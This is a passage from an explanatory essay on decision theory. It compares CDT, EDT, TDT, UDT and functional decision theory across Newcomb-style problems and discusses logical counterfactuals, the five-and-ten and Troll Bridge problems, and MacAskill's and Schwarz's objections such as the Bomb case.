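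With the original figures, two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and shooters lose almost 17 on average. Soares and Levinstein reply that factors outside FDT's control cause this loss. That sounds like Lewis's answer to the one-boxers, that the two-boxers never had a chance to get the million. But the reply is better supported in Soares and Levinstein's version of the case, because the people whom FDT does control gain by shooting. They concede that other versions would have different answers. If psychopathy also bypassed the agent's reasoning, the button case would need a similar graph, and the agent could no longer argue that pressing the button would make her a psychopath.

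### Groups, policies and the verdicts

Yudkowsky and Soares think that problems of this kind are common in ordinary life. Suppose that ten people will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote, and that getting to a voting booth costs each of them $1,000. If all ten are CDT agents and know it, each will vote only if she is already convinced that the other nine will. An FDT agent in a group of FDT agents sees that the others reason as she does, so she votes, even if she cares only about her own money.

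They apply the same idea to one person over time. Getting fit would take her a few dozen gym sessions and is worth $1,000,000 to her, while each session she skips is worth $1,000. A single session hardly affects her fitness, so a CDT agent skips today and again next week. An FDT agent who sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's expects to go next week if she goes today, so she goes. This stretches the formula, because she will have seen different things by next week, and a different x means a different node. The argument therefore needs an arrow or some other connection between the two nodes, and Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of when two procedures are similar enough to be connected.

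Dai's problem of the two rooms, where two copies must press different buttons, exposes a related weakness. The formula lets each copy set the node for her own label but not the other node. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred version of FDT the agent chooses a policy and then applies it to what she has observed. They use the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. FDT agents who choose policies solve the two-room problem as UDT1.1 agents do. Soares and Levinstein's conference paper also refers readers to Dai for the version they favour, so the preferred version of FDT is very close to UDT.

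The table compares the five theories. Yudkowsky and Dai didn't discuss every case, so some entries for TDT and UDT come from applying their rules. The EDT agent doesn't use the tickle defence, and when the CDT agent's choice is unstable, she deliberates as Joyce recommends. The entries for the button and Murder Lesion follow Soares and Levinstein's graphs. The table omits Chicken and other games in which each side wants the other to take its policy as given, because none of the newer theories settles them.

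| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor goes by eye colour | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
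| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Criminal's virus, once planted | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cosmic ray, agent expects to take $1 | $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
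| Death in Damascus | Either city | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Random coin for $1 | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Death on Olympus | Either city | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| Two boxes for sale | Buy one | Buy neither | Buy neither | Buy neither | Buy neither |
| Psychopath button | Probably don't press | Don't press | Don't press | Don't press | Don't press |
| Murder Lesion | Indifferent | Don't shoot | Shoot | Shoot | Shoot |
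| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, or undefined | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging with arithmetic | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, or undefined | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Alice's low card | Show | Show | Show | Hide | Hide |
| Two rooms, two labels | May fail | May fail | May fail | Wins with UDT1.1 | Wins if choosing policies |

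## Can the theories say what depends on a decision?

Most of FDT's verdicts in the table depend on a graph that Yudkowsky and Soares, or Soares and Levinstein, drew by hand. To draw her own graph, an agent would need to know what else would be different if her decision procedure returned a different output. This question is strange because the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, which returns the same output for the same input in every possible world. Philosophers call a "what if" question with a logically impossible supposition a counterpossible, and an FDT agent has to answer one for every option she rejects.

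Ordinary "what if" questions are easier to answer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes intervening on a variable as replacing the equation that determines it with the chosen value and leaving the other equations alone. As we would expect, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

Nobody knows how to do this with a fact of arithmetic. The function returns "one box" because of its own definition and the axioms of arithmetic, and deleting any of those would change far more than that one answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, and describe finding the right graph as "perhaps the largest open problem" in studying FDT.

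They considered having an agent ask what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible, instead of what would happen if her own function returned something else. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she actually uses. For the forecast to change along with her choice, she must also imagine that everyone who models her actual function gets the other function's answer, which again requires her function to return something it can't.

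Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. FDT agents also need to answer only a narrow range of questions, mainly about how other people's predictions would change, and humans seem to manage those. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly encouraging, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Fiona knows she will take one box. She has to say what would follow if her procedure returned "both boxes", which is more like a mathematician having to say what would follow if 7 weren't prime.

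### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein made two attempts at a precise rule, which they also present in a shorter paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. One uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, much as FDT later did, except that the agent sets the node to a whole policy.

This leaves open where the graph comes from. A detailed description of the world would mention molecules and not algorithms, so the agent would have to recognise which clumps of molecules were running her algorithm, even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. Finding all the exact copies wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1,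 while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. If the graph shows the connection correctly, the agent expects:

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

With an 80% match she should cooperate, but below 75% she should defect. The graph therefore has to show how strong each connection is. The strength is easy to find if the opponent's code contains the 80% figure. If the opponent is a person with a rough idea of how she thinks, there is no known rule for calculating the number.

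The other attempt does without a graph. It treats the whole environment as a program that computes an outcome, with the agent's algorithm somewhere inside it, and it looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies and check whether there is a proof that if the algorithm returns this policy, the environment produces this outcome.
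3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any outcome, return the policy that comes first in the alphabet.

In the case of the criminal with the virus, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. There is a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, because the copy of the code the criminal studies would refuse too, and he would leave the program alone. No such proof exists for paying, because he attacks programs that pay. The procedure therefore returns "refuse". It doesn't need separate information about where the copies are, since any valid proof must already take them into account.

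No computer could carry this out, because it requires knowing whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they wanted a definition of the best choice rather than a practical program. They are more worried that the definition applies only when a policy provably leads to one particular outcome, so it fails when the outcome depends on chance.

Predicting well can also hurt an agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't understand UDT but has heard that it predicts people well, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees that he will write 9, and writes 1. The outcome again depends on who commits first, and the human gets $9 to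 the agent's $1 even though he understands less.

The definition fails in another way when we use it to judge a simple program that always returns "low". Suppose the outcomes of "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return "medium". In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so we can also prove that if the program returns "medium", the outcome is 3. Following the procedure, we may then select "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" differently, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

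According to a 2014 result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, this can't happen when the procedure assesses itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome. It would then choose the policy and contradict the proof. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure finds the policy with the best provable outcome. The result depends on how the procedure searches, and programs that search differently can get much easier decisions wrong.

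### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, describes a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program has access to its own code and to the code of its environment, which pays out the value of whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

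In fact it takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose we can prove, of some statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb's theorem says that we can then prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
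2. The program will eventually find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false "if" clause and also counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning is simple enough for the program to prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

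Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, but that is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Searching for longer doesn't help, since a program that gave up early would have missed the proof and taken the $10. Experience wouldn't correct the mistake either, because the program never observes the result of taking the $10.

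Having the program look for short proofs first and act on whichever it finds works in this problem, because there is a very short proof that taking the $10 gets $10, but it can fail when the environment is harder to predict. A genuine proof then has to work through the environment's complications, while a spurious proof can skip them and so may come first. Making the program slightly unsure about itself isn't a reliable fix either. If it is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can still apply within that 95%. And if it believes that only a hardware fault would make it take the $10, it will judge that option by what happens to faulty machines, much as the EDT agent did with the cosmic ray.

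Garrabrant conjectured that the length of a proof might still separate real consequences from spurious ones. Roughly, a consequence would be real if deriving it from the supposition took a much shorter proof than refuting the supposition. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent who chooses between an option that pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and an option that pays 5. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the first option should be worth 10. But for an agent built in a certain way, the conjecture implies that the first option would have paid 0, as though choosing it would make arithmetic inconsistent.

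### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, presents this counterexample as a story that is easier to follow. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 1 to her, or stay where she is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge knows exactly how she reasons. If she crosses for a bad reason, he will blow up the bridge, which would be worse for her than staying. It seems she should cross, since getting to the other side is a good reason.

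An agent who relies on proofs won't cross. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) sketches the argument. Suppose she had proved that crossing would lead to an explosion. If she crossed anyway, she would be ignoring her own conclusion or using an inconsistent logic, and the troll would treat either as a bad reason and blow up the bridge. So if she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then it does. By Löb's theorem, she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so she doesn't cross, whatever probabilities she started with.

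Demski objects that the agent avoids crossing only because it would be a sign of her own insanity, and that her argument for this is circular. In *Troll Bridge* he compares her to the EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem. Both avoid an act because it would be evidence of an internal fault that would incline them towards it (a lesion for the EDT agent, an inconsistent logic for her). This is embarrassing for proof-based UDT, because critics fault EDT for avoiding acts merely because they are bad news.

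She could avoid the problem by ending her deliberation before she reached the proof. But she would need a rule for when to stop, and if she stopped because of this proof, she would already have to know it.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions an easier way to get the agent across the bridge, which is to use a notion of "what would happen if" that is separate from proof, such as one based on physical causation. The agent can then believe that the bridge would hold if she crossed, even though she has proved "if I cross, the bridge explodes" in the logician's sense. Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for theories of this kind. FDT could be one of them, because its graph needn't have an arrow from the agent's choice to the consistency of her logic. But then she can't obtain the graph by proving things, so the question of where it comes from remains. Demski was looking for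 a solution that would let the agent cross while still being certain of everything she had proved.

### Probabilities for mathematics

Progress has been better on the related problem of how to be uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives mathematical statements sensible probabilities before it can prove or refute them. Someone who buys and sells bets at those probabilities, using any strategy that a computer could carry out reasonably fast, can't make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This criterion resembles a classic argument for ordinary probability theory, that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Many other good properties follow from this criterion alone.

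This supplies much of what Dai had left to his "mathematical intuition subroutine". The engineer with the two calculators could use such an algorithm to bet on 678 times 987 before she did the multiplication. But she couldn't use it to work out what would have been different if the product had been another number, and *Logical Induction* lists counterpossible questions among the problems that need significant further work. An agent can use the algorithm to condition on its own choice while it is still unsure what that choice will be. Demski has pointed out that this makes the agent more like an EDT agent than an FDT agent.

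Demski thinks that simplified models give some reason for hope. One, modal UDT, uses provability logic, and the agent bases what she regards as possible on what she can prove. She has well-defined alternatives to compare even though her choice is already determined. Another model treats the decision problem as a single-player game, laid out as a tree of choices and chance events. Following UDT then means choosing the policy with the highest expected value over the whole tree, without having to suppose anything impossible. This covers many of the cases in the table. However, turning Newcomb's problem into a tree requires settling the disputed point of whether the predictor's forecast depends on the player's policy.

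### Schwarz on impossible suppositions

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the supposition at the centre of the theory makes sense. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If suppositions work like this in FDT, then supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. The philosopher William MacAskill has a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336, he gets one with radically different laws of nature and probably no atoms, where nothing is worth choosing.

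FDT's formula avoids reasoning from an impossibility such as a round square. The agent sets one node in a graph and recalculates the nodes downstream, rather than deriving the consequences of a false statement. The graph contains no arrow to geometry or to the laws of nature, but only because someone left it out, so the objection now applies to the graph. We still need a reason to think that the forecast should change when the node does and that the laws of nature shouldn't.

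Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While she supposes that her procedure returns "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it doesn't. She is then certain of the axioms but not of what they imply, which breaks the rules of probability.

In comments under MacAskill's essay, Demski offers logical induction as a substantial reply, since it keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring people to be certain of everything their beliefs imply. Demski concedes that it doesn't provide the counterpossibles that FDT needs. A more modest reply is that if the graph treats the procedure's output as just another variable, setting it leaves an ordinary probability distribution over the variables in the graph. The incoherence appears only if the agent also tries to include every logical connection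 between them, which no real agent could do, though an ideal one is supposed to.

This matters for Joyce's 1999 representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed applies to FDT. A theory that can use the theorem doesn't have to rest on intuitions about cases like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz says that FDT fails two of the theorem's opening conditions, which are that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something, and that she is certain she does an act under the supposition that she does it.

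The second condition is harder for FDT to meet, because drawing a graph doesn't help. If an FDT agent facing a blackmailer supposes that her procedure returns "refuse", she infers that the blackmailer would probably have left her alone, so under that supposition she probably doesn't refuse. Joyce's remark that decision theories differ only in their "epistemic perspective", which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, was mainly about CDT and EDT, and neither has this problem. Applying the theorem to policies instead of acts might solve FDT's problem. If the agent's procedure returns the policy of refusing whenever someone blackmails her, then she has that policy whether or not anyone does. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't check that the rest of the theorem still holds for policies, so their claim to it remains unproven.

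Another complaint is that the supposition is too general. We have a fair idea how to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time, but "FDT returns this output for this input" concerns every FDT agent who ever lived. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, such as whether FDT would still have given the same answers to other problems if it had answered one differently. If those answers would change too, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

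Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". Such agents could exist, so the supposition isn't impossible. It would work well enough in Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who has examined the agent would have noticed what kind of agent she was. It works less well in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. If the agent supposes that she is a cooperator, it doesn't follow that her twin is one too, unless she also supposes that they remain alike. Yudkowsky and Soares want the link to hold even between human and alien calculators. An agent who didn't require this could perhaps do without counterpossibles, but she would then need some other reason to cooperate with a twin.

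### Scots, habits and green boxes

Even if someone made sense of the supposition, an agent would still have to know which predictors her decision affects. MacAskill points out that a predictor only has to do better than chance, and needn't run her algorithm or anything like it. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He might know what she did on earlier occasions, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour because he knows she'll struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats most of these predictors like the one who goes by eye colour, and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its motivation, because people who favour one-boxing do so whether or not the predictor ran a simulation.

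Demski accepts that FDT should take both boxes against some of these predictors, and the nationality case supports him. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person. An English player will find the box empty whatever she does. If she knows the predictor's rule and her own nationality, even EDT tells her to take both boxes, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. There is a case for taking one box only if her choice gives her evidence that her nationality doesn't.

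The predictor who goes by past behaviour is harder for FDT to handle. If he has watched her play this same game, her earlier choices came from the procedure she is using now, so his forecast arguably depends on that procedure. But her memories have changed since then, so the inputs are slightly different, and there is no rule for how much difference is too much.

Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same question, because the driver need not model the hitchhiker's reasoning. He may just hear from her voice that she is lying. FDT can still recommend paying if the hitchhiker worked out in the desert what she would do in the city. She has then made the prediction herself, using her own decision procedure, and the driver only has to tell whether she is reporting it honestly. If she promised without thinking about what she would do, this argument doesn't apply.

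Demski doesn't deny that FDT takes both boxes too often. He mentions that simple formal versions of the theory go wrong in problems where the agent can simulate the predictor. He prefers to treat such cases as requirements for a future account of logical counterfactuals. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it supports MacAskill's description of FDT as a "promissory note".

### Where does a predictor begin?

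MacAskill's next objection begins with a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, that makes people take one box and also causes money to be put in the opaque box through some mindless process. FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. In a second case, someone checks for the condition and fills the box for people who have it because she can tell that they will take one box. Here FDT would presumably recommend taking only one. We can imagine many cases between these two, in which the person filling the box understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must flip FDT's recommendation, and MacAskill finds this implausible.

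Several people replied that every decision theory has sudden flips. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point you switch to the other. But when the hotels' prices are nearly equal, it hardly matters which you choose. In MacAskill's series, the difference in value between the options can also jump. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, FDT values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one if the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, and at $979,000 less if it does.

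A better reply is to let the agent be unsure whether the link exists, as Soares and Levinstein allow. If r is her probability that it does, the advantage of taking one box is

r × $979,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000

This changes smoothly with r, and the two options are equal when r is about 0.1%. Near that point, her choice matters little. With these prizes, she should take one box even if she thinks the person filling the boxes is very unlikely to count as a predictor.

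*When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026) proposes a similar series of cases to make the debate more productive. It starts with a lesion that affects people's desires, then moves to a lesion that affects which decision rule they use, and ends with Newcomb's problem. Anyone who disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem can ask at which step the disagreement starts. If it starts with the lesion that affects decision rules, people could argue about that simpler case instead. Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem was of this type, and he recommended chewing, as CDT does. But in their case of the button that kills psychopaths, Soares and Levinstein drew an arrow from the agent's procedure to her being a psychopath. They would need to explain why the lesion is a cause of a person's decision rule but psychopathy is a consequence of it.

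### Two calculators with opposite signs

Treating the link as something the agent is unsure about assumes that there is a fact about it, which MacAskill denies. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, both machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to read it. If so, there is no fact about whether a predictor's simulation is running the agent's algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice even in its defenders' favourite case.

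The example seems less damaging than the principle behind it. A commenter answered that the two calculators are obviously equivalent for any purpose an agent would have. If an agent outputs "two-box" while her simulation outputs "deux boîtes", she can see that the outputs correspond. Dai's 2009 version already allowed for this, because it counted programs whose answers depend on the agent's in a regular way, even if the answers aren't identical. When our calculator shows 7336, the foreign one shows −7336, however we describe the algorithms.

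The principle causes more trouble when any interpretation is allowed. On many accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if we can match the system's states to the algorithm's, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost any system to almost any algorithm. MacAskill suggests that some process in the US economy might match FDT's algorithm. An agent choosing between boxes would then have to imagine that her choice changed the economy too. Ruling out contrived matches seems sensible, but doing so requires a criterion for what makes a match contrived.

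Demski agrees that a good account must not have this result, and he calls the lack of such an account a big challenge. His main defence is that other people need one too, since anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain carries out must believe there is a fact about which ones it carries out. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals might be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities. The first point does not apply to anyone who rejects computational theories of mind. The second would mean that two well-informed FDT agents could disagree about whether to take one box without either being mistaken.

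### Does causal decision theory owe as much?

Demski has said that he would regard the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals as damning if any other approach could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. CDT agents need a causal graph, and CDT includes no method for finding it. He adds that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might easily conclude that it controls the simulation, since the two always act alike, and might find it harder to work out that they run on separate computers with no causal link.

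Soares and Fallenstein also called CDT underspecified. A causal graph has a single node for the agent's act, but a real machine consists of transistors that can break or overheat, and choices that take more computation produce more heat. It is hard to say which part of the machine is "the act", especially if the agent is spread over several computers.

Philosophers have found a further problem for CDT if the laws of nature are deterministic. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) argues that standard accounts of counterfactuals have to say that if you had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have been broken or the world would have been different all the way back to its beginning. He argues that both options cause trouble for CDT, and proposes an account that avoids them. Schwarz explains why he isn't convinced in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals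 without miracles and backtracking*.

CDT also leaves some questions unanswered, but they seem less serious. Demski's most ambitious argument was that physics is ultimately mathematics, so a CDT agent who asks what would happen if she acted differently is also asking about a mathematical impossibility. Another commenter replied that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask how it would develop if we suddenly changed its state, and that this question is well defined and involves no contradiction. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT agents imagine their decision procedure returning one action while their body performs another. He says that a causal theorist who considers taking one box can imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" as well.

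CDT's unsolved problems also tend to arise in unusual cases. The puzzle about determinism matters most when an agent's winnings depend on the laws of nature or the distant past, for instance if she has bet on them. In everyday life she can usually find out what causes what, and Pearl has explained how to do this from observation and experiment. Experiments could help an FDT agent to some extent. She could show a predictor many different programs and check whether his forecasts follow their code or the colour of the machines they run on. But she can't make her own function return a different value and see what else changes. FDT still lacks an account of what depends on that value, and it needs one even for Newcomb's problem. In the simplest cases, such as an exact copy or a predictor who runs the agent's code, functional decision theorists can reasonably say that everyone knows what depends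 on it. They can't yet say this about the ten voters who each reason in roughly the same way, or about two prisoners who grew up in the same town.

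## Is it rational to take an option known to be worse?

FDT sometimes recommends the worse option even when the agent can see exactly what each option will bring her and everyone agrees about what depends on her decision. For example, it recommends leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box. MacAskill thinks this is a more basic fault than the gaps in the theory, and he devised a case in which the agent loses far more than $1,000.

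### The bomb

In MacAskill's case, called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and put nothing there if the simulated agent took Left. The predictor's error rate was only one in a trillion trillion (10^24). In a note, the predictor wrote that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

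The agent is the last person in the universe. She is happy, and she will never meet anyone else or face another prediction, so her choice can't affect her reputation. (It's hard to say what the last person in the universe would do with $100, so the sum is best read as standing for some small loss.)

CDT and EDT agents take Right. An FDT agent takes Left, because she compares the two policies as they looked before the predictor acted. Let B be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Suppose also that she takes Left whenever it is empty, since that is free.

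- If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent pays nothing. Once in 10^24 cases the predictor errs and the agent burns. The average cost is B ÷ 10^24.
- If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this too and plants the bomb, so the agent pays $100. The average cost is a tiny fraction of a cent under $100.

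Left is therefore the better policy unless B is more than $10^26, very roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. Heighn, a LessWrong writer who has defended FDT in several posts, gives the same figure in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* and concludes that taking Left is correct for anyone who values her life at less than that.

Some people who would say that no amount of money could make up for burning to death still drive to the shops to save a few dollars, though the chance of dying in a fire on the way is far greater than one in 10^24. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that the case seems so damaging to FDT mainly because people handle tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and carried the same risk of burning to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000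 fine and letting the predictor make more mistakes. If she errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine in Left still takes Left and pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100, so MacAskill's objection applies even when nobody burns to death.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world or about what each option would give her, she should take the option that gives her the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because there are no uncertain outcomes to average over. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle.

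FDT violates the principle because the agent doesn't update on the bomb in front of her. If she did, Left would be certain to burn her and Right would be certain to cost her $100. Instead, she sets the node for what her procedure returns when she sees a bomb in Left. Setting it to "Left" also changes the simulation's choice, so in the world she imagines, the box is almost certainly empty and she keeps her $100.

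MacAskill expects some readers to object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. Even if she were only 99.9% sure that the object in the box was a bomb, Left would still be a terrible choice for anyone who updates.

### What did the simulation see?

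A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the story leaves out whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left, and FDT's recommendation depends on this. Suppose she saw an empty box. She would take it because it's free, and the predictor would leave the real box empty. An agent who then finds a bomb there knows that something has gone wrong. She can take Right without affecting the prediction, which was about what she does when she sees an empty box. FDT and UDT both recommend Right in this version.

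The objection therefore works only if the predictor considered what the agent would do if she saw the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restates the case with transparent boxes and a prediction about exactly the situation the agent is in. In this version, the compromise of taking Left unless there's a bomb in it also fails. The predictor foresees that such an agent would take Right on seeing a bomb, so he plants one and she pays $100.

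Another commenter thought it more probable that the agent had been misinformed about the predictor than that such a rare mistake had happened. For someone who updates, that's another reason to take Right. An FDT agent can't treat the bomb as evidence in this way, but any doubts she had beforehand still affect her decision. Suppose that burning is as bad for her as losing $10 million, and that she initially thought there was a one in 10,000 chance of a bomb in Left whatever she was going to do. That possibility alone makes a policy of taking Left cost $1,000 on average, while the policy saves her less than $100. So FDT would also recommend Right.

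It's hard to imagine evidence that would remove this sort of doubt about a predictor, so a sensible follower of FDT would not end up burning. MacAskill can reply that he was asking what FDT implies for someone who has no such doubt, and that the answer is still absurd.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

The same conflict arises with much less extreme numbers in mechanical blackmail, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares present as a success for FDT. It works like Soares and Fallenstein's story about the virus, but with smaller sums. A blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish information that costs her and the agent $1,000,000 each unless the agent pays her $1,000. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

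Yudkowsky and Soares first make the blackmailer's predictions perfect, then suppose that she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. If 10,000 agents would pay, all of them get the letter and lose $1,000 each. If 10,000 would refuse, nine get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, an average of $900 across the group. Refusing is the cheaper policy, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying $1,000 would save her $1,000,000.

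Paying becomes the better policy once the error rate exceeds 0.1%. (The paper has the agent paying at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.) FDT therefore protects against blackmail less than it first seems to. If a blackmailer could convince FDT agents that she attacks, by accident or on purpose, slightly more than one in a thousand of those who refuse, they would all pay her. This is another form of the problem of who commits first.

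Schwarz sets the price of giving in to blackmail at $1 to make refusal look as foolish as possible. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became known, and a single payment to a blackmailer would keep it secret. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, so even an FDT agent could find herself in this position. She is also certain she'll never be in a similar one again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay.

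The low price makes FDT's advice to refuse look worse, but it also means that FDT gives this advice in fewer cases. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. She would pay a blackmailer who was wrong 1% of the time, like the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem. But if the blackmailer predicts well enough, she accepts ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

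### Judging from before the bomb

Defenders of FDT don't dispute this arithmetic. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, says that an FDT agent who finds the bomb is like a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and lost. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, says that condemning the FDT agent is like calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

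I don't think either comparison works, because the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome, while the agent in Bomb knows it before choosing. The commenter from MIRI also gives an example that avoids this problem. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. Nobody will make her pay if she loses, but the predictor pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid had they lost. People who pay their losses gain 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar when she loses, so she never collects $2 when she wins. This is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, and many people will find paying more natural here because it resembles settling a debt.

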